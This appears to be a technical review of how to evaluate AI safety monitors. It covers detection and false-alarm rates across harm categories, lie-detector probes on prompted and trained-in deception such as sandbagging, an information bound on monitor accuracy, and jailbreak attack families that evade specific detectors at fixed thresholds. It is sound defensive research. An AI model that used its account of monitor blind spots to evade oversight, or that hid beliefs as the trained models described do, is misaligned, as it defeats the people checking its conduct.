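Even with careful reference labels, a monitor's sensitivity depends on which kinds of harm the test set contains. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy differed between harm categories, and other monitors show much larger differences.

### Why some harm is easier to catch

Some harm is contained in a passage that a monitor could quote, such as a threat or a line of code that makes a private file public. Other harm is spread across a long text and isn't clear from any one sentence. For example, a model that abandons a correct answer because the user hinted at a wrong one may write a page of reasonable-looking steps that lead to the wrong answer. An action can also be wrong only because of its context. It is normal for a robot to switch on a stove when asked, but the action is harmful if the person giving the order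 wants to burn somebody.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested harm that depends on context. They attached harmful reasons to five tasks for a simulated kitchen robot, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They worded each of the 51 reasons three ways (implied, direct and blunt) and paired it with a harmless reason of similar length for the same task. Three text monitors (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard) flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions but only 0% to 6% of the implied ones.

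Human annotators recognised the implied harm in 82% of the instructions they read, although they also called 10% of the harmless ones harmful. The monitors flagged none of the harmless ones. Most monitors could stop at least half of the implied-harm runs only if their thresholds were lowered enough to flag about 10% of ordinary robot instructions. The sample is small and comes from a single simulated kitchen, but a gap of more than 75 percentage points between the detection rates of people and monitors is unlikely to be due to chance.

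### Misses and false alarms in three categories

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, compared 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. The cases form 1,505 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless response to the same task. They fall into three categories:

| Category | Cases | How the researchers obtained the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Two answers to a harmful request that human raters had already compared, or secure and insecure code for the same task |
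| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Maths, science and moral questions with a hint at a wrong answer, kept only if the model was right without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Tasks with a loophole or a bad incentive, where two annotators agreed that the model had exploited it |

Specification gaming means doing well on the stated measure of a task while defeating the task's purpose, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without doing the calculation.

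Miss rates over the whole benchmark ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less harm tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Yang and colleagues found that safety violations had the lowest miss rates. Monitors missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms for it. Both rates were moderate for specification gaming, though they varied widely between monitors.

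They give detailed figures for four monitors. Each cell below shows the miss rate, then the false-positive rate, then Youden's J calculated from the two:

| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47%, 0.52 | 33%, 21%, 0.46 | 10%, 65%, 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 40%, 0.54 | 24%, 18%, 0.58 | 21%, 55%, 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52%, 0.34 | 49%, 14%, 0.37 | 38%, 47%, 0.15 |
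| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29%, 0.22 | 29%, 25%, 0.46 | 18%, 50%, 0.32 |

Three of the four monitors miss a far smaller share of safety violations than of sycophantic responses, but they also flag many more harmless responses in the safety category. For these three, J, which accounts for both errors, is about the same in the two categories and clearly lowest for specification gaming. The fourth monitor, GPT-4o-mini, misses almost half of the safety violations and has its lowest J in that category. The ranking of categories can therefore change with the measure and the monitor. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

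Some of the errors may come from the labels. For harmful requests, the benchmark bases its labels on human raters' preferences between two answers. A rater can prefer the less harmful of two bad answers, so some flags counted as false alarms in the safety category may be correct. In the sycophancy category, every harmful response ends in a wrong answer. A monitor that can solve the problem could flag the error without detecting that a hint caused it, and a monitor weak at mathematics could miss the response because it can't tell that the answer is wrong.

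#### Asking the monitor for evidence

Yang and colleagues also used a second prompt, which asked the monitor to name the misbehaviour, grade its severity and quote the offending text. With this prompt, all four monitors missed less harm overall, but three raised more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 1% of safety violations instead of 6%, but its false alarms in that category rose from 40% to 66%. Its overall J fell from 0.49 to 0.35, and J also fell for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Only Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds, and its J rose from 0.31 to 0.44.

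The researchers suggest that asking a monitor for quotations encourages it to over-interpret text that looks harmful. The request helps less with sycophancy, where there may be no single passage to quote. DeepSeek-V3 missed 37% of sycophancy with the evidence prompt, up from 33%. An evaluator who changes a monitor's prompt should measure both misses and false alarms again in every category, because a lower overall miss rate may only mean that the monitor now flags more of everything.

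### Training on one category can increase misses in another

Training a monitor on unsafe code, which is easier to collect than specification gaming, can make it worse at detecting specification gaming. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Training on unsafe code cut its miss rate on unsafe code from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%, but raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code to 86%. Even after training on their full set of 153,581 examples, its miss rate on unseen specification gaming was 70%, compared with 49% before any training.

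The miss rates alone suggest that training destroyed an existing skill. The researchers repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, and its false-positive rates point to a different explanation. The cells again show the miss rate, the false-positive rate and J:

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on unsafe code | Trained on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 15%, 40%, 0.46 | 0%, 3%, 0.97 | 36%, 25%, 0.40 |
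| Specification gaming in code | 43%, 47%, 0.10 | 90%, 1%, 0.09 | 44%, 19%, 0.37 |
| Specification gaming in answers | 37%, 13%, 0.50 | 56%, 0%, 0.44 | 35%, 2%, 0.63 |

Before training, the monitor could barely distinguish specification gaming in code from honest work, with a J of 0.10. Training on unsafe code hardly changed J but made the monitor flag far less code, so its misses doubled and its false alarms almost disappeared. A lower threshold might reduce the misses, but the monitor had little ability to tell the two apart even before training.

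Training on harmful answers to questions did transfer to specification gaming in code, where J rose from 0.10 to 0.37 because false alarms fell and misses stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues describe generalisation to unseen categories as weak or worse than before, which fits the results for unsafe code better than these. In either case, a test set with the same categories as the training data would have been a poor guide to how the monitor does on other categories. Evaluators should find out what a monitor's developers trained it on and test it on some categories they left out.

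### Lie detectors on new types of lie

Researchers have studied transfer between categories most closely in lie detection. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains lies and honest replies from open language models. The lies vary in subject and in what leads the model to tell them. A model counts as lying if it states something it believes to be false, so the evaluator needs evidence of what the model believes, such as its answer to the same question under neutral conditions.

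Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, alongside standard training data. They then tested the probes on four types of lie from Liars' Bench. A simple linear probe, reading activations about two-thirds of the way through the Mistral Small model, gave these results:

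| Type of lie | Sensitivity | AUROC | AUROC after training on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 99% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 10% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question | 76% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0% | 0.13 | 0.95 |

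The probe's sensitivity ranged from 99% to zero at the same threshold. The 76% in the third row is less impressive than it looks. An AUROC of 0.31 means honest replies usually scored higher than lies, so the probe probably flagged most of the honest replies too. For denials of dangerous knowledge, honest replies almost always scored higher than lies.

The last column comes from probes the researchers trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half. These probes read activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", so the comparison is not exact. Still, their high scores suggest the model's activations contained a usable signal that the first probe did not pick up. Moustafa and colleagues also varied the kind of lie in the extra training data. No kind was best for all four tests, and the full mixture was never the best.

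*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found a similar problem with probes trained on Liars' Bench itself. The researchers trained them on replies to true-or-false questions in which the model was sometimes instructed to lie. Across four language models, AUROC averaged 0.99 on this type of lie and 0.67 on new types. On wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data kept improving results on the familiar type but slightly worsened average results on new types. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

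von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide direct evidence for this kind of shortcut. They built three tests in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it. One asks a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will get this wrong. The other two tests make the false answer more likely than the true one, or make it match the beliefs of a character the model is playing. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test.

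#### Lies from instructions and lies from training

In most of these experiments, researchers induce lies with a prompt. A model that has learned during training to hide something is more worrying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to conceal a belief or behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics. For three detectors, median balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing) fell from 81–85% on prompted lies to 50–65% on trained ones.

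The threshold caused part of this drop. One probe's balanced accuracy fell to 52%, close to guessing, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so it retained some ability to rank lies above honest replies. The lies also differed in subject, not just in origin. To separate the two effects, the researchers prompted ordinary models to keep the user's gender secret. Two of the three detectors did little better than chance on these models too, so they can fail even when the model hasn't been trained to keep the secret. The third still had a balanced accuracy of 85%, which suggests that training caused its drop on the trained models.

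A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also found mislabelled examples in the part of Liars' Bench about dangerous knowledge, and little evidence that most earlier models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors may therefore sometimes appear to fail because the researchers testing them haven't established what the model believed.

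### Weak monitors and missing information

A monitor can have low sensitivity in a category because it fails to use the evidence it has. It can also fail because the record contains no evidence, in which case no prompt or stronger model will help. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a bound that separates these causes:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + *TV*/2

Here *TV* is the total variation distance between the records of good and bad conduct that the monitor receives. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of records, between the share of bad-conduct records that fall in the set and the share of good-conduct records that do. It is 0 if good and bad conduct produce each record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

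If a monitor flags a fixed set of records, its sensitivity is the share of all bad-conduct records that fall in the set, and its false-positive rate is the share of all good-conduct records that do. Youden's J is the difference between these shares, so it cannot exceed *TV*. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so it cannot exceed (1 + *TV*)/2. A monitor that flags some records at random does no better, because its J is an average of the J values of monitors that flag fixed sets.

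Suppose the records look like this:

| What the record shows | Good conduct | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 90% | 70% |
| Something odd | 10% | 30% |

The largest difference is 30% − 10%, so *TV* is 0.2 and balanced accuracy can be at most 60%. A monitor reaches this by flagging every odd record, which gives a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity also cannot exceed the false-positive rate plus *TV*. If the monitor may flag only 1% of good conduct, its sensitivity can therefore be at most 21%. In this example it would be 3%, because odd records are three times as common under bad conduct.

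#### How far monitors fall below the bound

Nobody knows *TV* for real misbehaviour, so Xu built cases where it is known exactly. A user of a shared service asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The assistant gives the user's own address or, if the system leaks, another customer's. A coin flip decides which of two plausible addresses belongs to the user, so a single record contains no clue to whether a leak occurred, and *TV* is 0. Xu then replaced some leaked addresses with the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type. *TV* equals the share of leaks with this visible mistake.

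Nine language models served as monitors, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a *TV* of 0, they scored about 50%, the best possible score at that level. At a *TV* of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the field scored 100%. The language models averaged 60.9%, and individual models fell 30 to 49 points below the best possible score.

Most of this shortfall came from the models not being told what to check. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference at a *TV* of 0, as the bound requires. The remaining 16 points are unexplained and could reflect limited ability. Xu found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its shortfall, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

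A monitor may also lack the outside knowledge it needs to use the evidence. In another test, every leak showed the same valid address. Someone who knew to look for that address would have caught every leak, so *TV* was again 1. But nothing in a record identified it as the address to look for, and the models scored 49.8%. Xu therefore divides a monitor's errors into those that no monitor could avoid, those that come from missing background knowledge, and those that come from failing to use the information it has.

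Monitors need a second run to detect some misbehaviour. To find out whether an answer depends on another customer's data, an evaluator can change that data and repeat the request. On leaks with no visible clue, the monitors scored 50.5% when given only one run and 50.4% when told to imagine the second. They scored 65.8% when given a real second run, and 90.0% when also given a rule for comparing the two answers. The same method worked less consistently for sycophancy, where the second run reverses the user's stated opinion. The average was 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini stayed at 50%.

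These cases are artificial, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. Newer monitors may need less instruction, but the same bound applies to them. Outside such experiments, evaluators can still learn something about *TV*, because if anyone does well on the same records, the evidence must be there. The people who read Karne and Balaji's robot instructions flagged 82% of the implied-harm cases and 10% of the harmless ones, a J of 0.72. If that sample is representative, *TV* is at least about 0.72, so missing information cannot explain why the monitors caught at most 6%. If neither people nor monitors can do better than chance, the evaluator should consider giving them more information, such as logs or a second run.

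### Choosing categories and pairing cases

Evaluators should fix the categories before they see a monitor's results. Suppose a monitor's true sensitivity is 80% in each of ten categories, and each category is tested with 30 harmful cases. There is a 47% chance that measured sensitivity will be 67% or lower in at least one category through luck alone. Evaluators who try many groupings afterwards will almost always find an apparent weakness, or a grouping that hides a real one.

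Categories based only on topic can miss the differences that matter most. A request about fraud may be blunt or indirect, and the harm may appear in one sentence or be spread over a long conversation, so it helps to record how the harm appears as well as its topic. The source of the test cases also matters. Karne's figures imply that WildGuard flagged about 33% of the indirectly worded requests from one public benchmark, Aegis 2.0, but 65% of those from HarmBench. The wording level and the threshold were the same, so the two benchmarks must differ in some other way, perhaps in the harms they cover.

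There also have to be few enough categories for each to contain enough cases. Karne divided 647 requests into eight harm categories, ranging from 130 requests about hate and harassment to 37 about computer attacks and 21 in a leftover group. For each category, he reported the ratio of monitors' flag rate on requests the protected model refused to their flag rate on requests it answered, rather than their sensitivity. With indirect wording, the model answered about 21 of the 37 requests about computer attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of these, so its ratio was infinite. Before collecting data, an evaluator can merge categories that will be this small or plan to collect more cases for them. The number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

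Each harmful case should have a harmless counterpart on the same task. This gives every category its own false-positive rate. Without those rates, the differences in *AutoMonitor-Bench* would have been misleading. Pairing cases also prevents a monitor from scoring well just by recognising the topic. If all the harmful cases are about explosives and all the harmless ones are about cooking, a monitor that flags every mention of explosives will get a perfect score.

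The two examples in a pair can still differ in ways that reveal which is which. In their main dataset, von Klinski and colleagues got true answers from a model acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same model playing characters such as a flat-earther. The instructions alone were enough to identify the false answers. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same character's instructions, and many of the probes did worse.

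Careful reading may not reveal such clues. In the first version of Xu's benchmark, two frontier language models checked all 40 types of personal detail and reported that a single record could not reveal a leak. But in 25 of the 28 pairs where a comparison was possible, the leaked value was the larger or later one. Removing this clue invalidated three of Xu's earlier findings. The benchmark now prevents the problem by using a coin flip to decide which value is the user's own. An evaluator who cannot assign cases at random can check for clues with a very simple classifier. One that only counted words separated Karne and Balaji's harmful instructions from their harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97, so even pairs on the same task can differ clearly in vocabulary.

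Pairing favours clear cases. Yang and colleagues kept a specification-gaming task only if it had a clear contrast and two annotators agreed. This improves the labels but removes many cases near the line between harmful and harmless, where monitors make more mistakes. Evaluators can collect those cases as a separate group, even if some have no natural counterpart.

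## How to test attack families at a fixed false-alarm rate

People who want help with a harmful task can ask for it directly or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. An attack family is a set of jailbreak attempts made by the same method, such as added suffixes, translation, role-play, persuasion or automated rewriting. The attack changes the prompt but not the intended harm, so a test has to record both the attack and the harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies every prompt once by its harm and once by how the attack works. It divides attacks into four broad families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and assigns each attack to a single mechanism.

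Every harm category can have harmless counterparts, but some attack families have none. For example, people don't add optimised suffixes to harmless requests. Testers therefore have to measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and they should use the same rate for every monitor they compare. The harmless sample should include role-play and translation, since both occur in harmless requests.

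### Setting the threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a false-positive budget, the share of harmless prompts that the monitor may flag.
2. Score a random sample of harmless prompts like those expected in use, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags that share of them.
3. Run the monitor on a fresh sample of harmless prompts and record the share it flags. This is the realised false-positive rate.
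4. Keep the threshold where it is, measure sensitivity for each attack family, and report it together with the realised rate.

For a budget α, the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the harmless scores. Only the highest scores determine it, so a strict budget needs a large sample. With a 1% budget and 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false-positive rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 200 prompts the range is 0.1% to 2.8%, and with the 10,000 that Karne used it is 0.8% to 1.2%. The fresh sample has the same limitation, since five false alarms among 500 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%.

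The right false-alarm budget depends on how often the monitor runs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the harmless tool outputs in the AgentDojo benchmark. Since a task usually involves several outputs, these false alarms would have stopped 69% of the tasks. Even with a budget of 1% per output, a task with ten outputs would have a 9.6% chance of a false alarm if the errors were independent.

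### Thresholds that do not transfer

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the most detailed test of thresholds across attack families. They compared four internal detectors, which read signals inside the protected model. MTK compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 1,600 stored examples, half harmless and half harmful. GradSafe works similarly but uses gradients, the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model. HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal, and the fourth detector is a linear probe. Their baseline was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model.

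They ran these on four small open source models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. First, they set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, and measured these false-positive rates:

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
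| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance could have produced false-positive rates up to about 9%, but most of the rates are higher. Sample size does not explain the excess, because setting MTK's threshold on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave a lower false-positive rate. MTK and the probe also used some Dolly prompts as harmless reference examples, which made other Dolly prompts score low and lowered both thresholds.

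A threshold that is too low makes a monitor look more sensitive. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with a threshold set on Dolly but 57.0% with one set on ToxicChat. Reporting 96.5% sensitivity "at a 5% false-positive rate" would have been wrong for real users, because the monitor would have flagged almost 24% of their harmless prompts at the Dolly threshold.

The same thing happens with monitors that read only text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of Prompt Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta, to flag 1% of one set of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the larger version flagged 14.5% of harmless documents and 19.2% of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 67% of the tool outputs in a customer-service benchmark. Detectors that raised many false alarms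 on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, so a test on similar traffic is informative even if the match is not exact.

Updating the protected model can also change the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its 1% threshold fixed while replacing the underlying model with a newer version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so an evaluator who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1% without any new labels. Sensitivity must then be measured again using harmful prompts.

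### Large gaps between families

Once Tehabsim and colleagues had reset MTK's thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its realised false-positive rates were between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its results for five of the twelve attack families are below. Each cell shows AUROC, then sensitivity:

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffix | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
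| Translation | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| Machine-evolved templates | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| Persuasion | 0.916, 24.3% | 0.922, 40.5% | 0.860, 32.4% | 0.845, 27.0% |
| Automated rewriting | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

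No attack family is the hardest to detect on every model. MTK caught every attack from one family of suffix attacks on Mistral and almost none on Llama 3, while the pattern was nearly reversed for machine-evolved templates. Detection can also vary within a broad category such as suffix attacks. MTK caught 88% to 95% of attacks from a second suffix family on every model except Llama 2.

The 500 prompts behind the suffix row all contain the same underlying request, so the result might reflect only how MTK handles that request. To check, the researchers combined the attack with 850 different requests. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 11.2%, 0.7%, 99.9% and 1.8% on the four models. When they removed the suffixes, MTK caught 93.5% of the requests on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3, so on these models the suffix was hiding requests that MTK could otherwise detect. On Vicuna, MTK caught only 6.7% even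 without the suffix. Evaluators who also test the plain version of each request can tell whether the attack hid it or the monitor would have missed it anyway.

At a 1% false-alarm budget, sensitivity was much lower. MTK's average ranged from 12.5% to 36.9% across the four models. The linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average of any internal detector, 41.6%. The perplexity filter averaged only 12% to 25% even at a 5% budget, but at 1% it caught every prompt in the first suffix family on three of the four models.

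These figures probably overstate protection against a determined attacker, because the prompts came from published attacks and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. Some families were also small, and the persuasion row had only 37 prompts. The source models are old and small, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A monitor can miss an attack family because it scores the attacks no higher than harmless prompts, a ranking failure that no choice of threshold will fix. On Llama 3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 on the first suffix family, so it nearly always scored these attacks below harmless prompts. In a threshold failure, the attacks score higher than most harmless prompts but still fall below the threshold. For example, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on the same family on Llama 2, but its sensitivity was 11.4%.

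A simple model shows how unusual that combination is. Suppose harmless and harmful scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and their means are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) and sensitivity = Φ(*d* − *z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.942 gives a *d* of 2.22, and so a sensitivity of Φ(0.58), or about 72%. MTK's sensitivity was 60 points lower because of where this family's scores lie.

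AUROC is the average share of harmless prompts that a harmful prompt outscores. If every attack in a family outscored exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flagged the top 5% of harmless prompts would miss every attack. The suffix family on Llama 2 is close to this. When the realised false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% (from 27 to 38 of the 500 harmless test prompts), sensitivity rose from 11.4% to 100%. Almost 89% of the attacks therefore scored within a band that contained only 2.2% of harmless prompts.

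The same reasoning gives the lowest sensitivity that a given AUROC allows. Attacks above the threshold can outscore at most all harmless prompts, and attacks below it can outscore at most a share 1 − α. So AUROC cannot exceed *Se* + (1 − *Se*)(1 − α), which rearranges to

*Se* ≥ (AUROC − (1 − α)) / α.

At a 5% false-positive rate, an AUROC of 0.962 guarantees a sensitivity of at least 24%, while an AUROC of 0.95 or lower does not guarantee that the monitor catches any attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the AUROC must be at least 0.995 to guarantee that the monitor catches at least half of the attacks in a family.

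Where scores are this tightly bunched, sensitivity at a single threshold is unreliable. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on 1,000 prompts could easily have an actual rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. It is safer to report each family's sensitivity at several false-positive rates around the budget. This would distinguish the abrupt change on Llama 2 from MTK's more stable failure on the same family with Llama 3.

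Some failures come from both the threshold and the ranking. Biswas also tested a small language model as a judge on injections that change how an AI carries out its task. The judge missed 80.5% of them despite an AUROC of 0.909, and Biswas attributes this entirely to the threshold. The threshold was too high, since the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents instead of the intended 1%. But in the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.909 gives a sensitivity of about a third at a 1% false-positive rate, so resetting the threshold might still leave most of the attacks undetected. On the same injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an AUROC of 0.625 and missed 69% while flagging 14.5% of harmless documents, which is mainly a ranking failure.

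### How reference and training examples affect families

MTK's scores depend on which examples it stores. At each layer of the model, it finds the *k* harmless examples nearest to the prompt and calculates their average rank among all the examples:

average rank = (*k* + 1)/2 + (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ)/*k*

Here *m*ⱼ is the number of harmful examples closer to the prompt than the *j*-th nearest harmless one. With *k* = 3 and no harmful examples nearby, the average rank is 2. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are 0, 1 and 2, the average rank is 3. MTK flags prompts whose ranks follow an unusual pattern across the layers. On three of the four models, prompts from the first suffix family had fewer harmful examples nearby than ordinary harmless prompts did.

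Tehabsim and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful examples with examples of that suffix attack, none of them from the test set. In a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They refitted the detector and reset the 5% threshold each time. Each cell shows sensitivity to the suffix family, then the mean for the other eleven families, averaged over three sets of examples:

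| Examples | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Control | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| With suffix attacks | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples solved the suffix problem but reduced average sensitivity to the other families by about six or seven points. On Llama 2, sensitivity to the other families also fell, but it fell as much in the control, so the suffix examples were probably not the cause. On Mistral, sensitivity to the other families collapsed. Anyone who updates a monitor with examples of a new attack should therefore test the old families again.

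Sensitivity can also depend on which examples are randomly chosen. MTK's sensitivity to the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100% when the researchers redrew its examples for Mistral and kept everything else fixed. The 100% in the earlier table comes from the random seed in MTK's published configuration. Across 50 seeds, which also changed other parts of the test, the median sensitivity was 30.3%. The published seeds gave the highest average AUROC of about 50 runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers don't conclude why, but they recommend reporting results for several draws.

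Training data can have a similar effect on monitors that store no examples. In Liu's tests at a 1% false-positive rate, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, although not the attacks in the test. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in the customer-service benchmark, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those with new ones, so training on the instructions made no visible difference when the surrounding text was of a new kind.

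Attack families also differ in how much a few examples help the monitor. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stores attacks it missed in the input but recognised from the model's output. A few stored prompts raised its sensitivity to nearly 100% for several families that use fixed templates. Its sensitivity to automated rewriting rose much less because those prompts vary more in meaning.

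Other results suggest that training on every attack family is sometimes unnecessary. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that looks for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When one attack family at a time was left out of training, the detector still caught 99.98% of the prompts from the missing families, with no false alarms. But all four families had the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports average rejection rates between 96.4% and 98.3% whether training used one attack family, three families or only plain harmful requests. Its method modifies the protected model instead of monitoring it, and the rate for one family could be well below the average.

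### A separate threshold for each family

If a monitor scores one attack family lower than the rest, a lower threshold for that family may help. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) suggest lowering a small text classifier's threshold whenever a prompt resembles a family of structured prompts that give a harmful request a harmless-looking form. At its default threshold of 0.25, the classifier caught none of 60 such prompts. At 0.03 it caught all 60, and none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027.

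But if the lower threshold causes no false alarms, the classifier could use it for every prompt. The harmless prompts came from a curated collection that had also supplied training data, and the researchers didn't test any traffic from real users. The classifier's reported precision at the default threshold is 95.2%, which implies about 120 false alarms on a test set of this size. This is hard to reconcile with a highest harmless score of 0.027.

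If a lower threshold causes false alarms, using it for only one attack family depends on recognising that family first. Suppose a monitor catches every attack in a family at the lower threshold and none at the usual one. If software recognises 70% of these attacks, sensitivity is 70%. Suppose the software also mistakes 10% of harmless prompts for the family, and the monitor flags 8% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 1.25%, which exceeds a 1% budget. An evaluator should therefore test the recognition software and both thresholds together as a single monitor. Picking the best threshold for each family after seeing the results would give sensitivities that no monitor in use could achieve, because real prompts aren't labelled by family.

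Running two different monitors on every prompt avoids this problem. If a flag from either one counts, and each threshold keeps its monitor's false-positive rate at or below 0.5% on real traffic, the combined rate is at most 1%. The perplexity filter would pair well with an internal detector, since it caught suffix attacks that the internal detectors missed.

### Results for monitors in current use

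Few studies report results by attack family for widely used monitors at a fixed false-positive rate. Chang and colleagues tested three at their default settings: Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's moderation service and the first version of Prompt Guard. The table shows the share of attacks each one caught. The suffix and rewriting attacks targeted ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model:

| Attack family | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI Moderation | Prompt Guard |
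|---|---|---|---|
| A role-play template | 49.0% | 55.2% | 100% |
| Encoded text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Added suffix | 61.9% | 51.2% | 18.1% |
| Automated rewriting | 66.9% | 54.4% | 34.4% |
| **False-positive rate** | **0.1%** | **2.2%** | **0.6%** |

Each monitor has a large gap between its best and worst attack families. Comparing the monitors is harder because their false-positive rates differ. Llama Guard 4 flagged about one in 1,000 harmless prompts, so with a 1% false-positive budget it could use a lower threshold and would probably catch more attacks. ChatGPT wrote most of the harmless prompts, so real traffic could give different false-positive rates.

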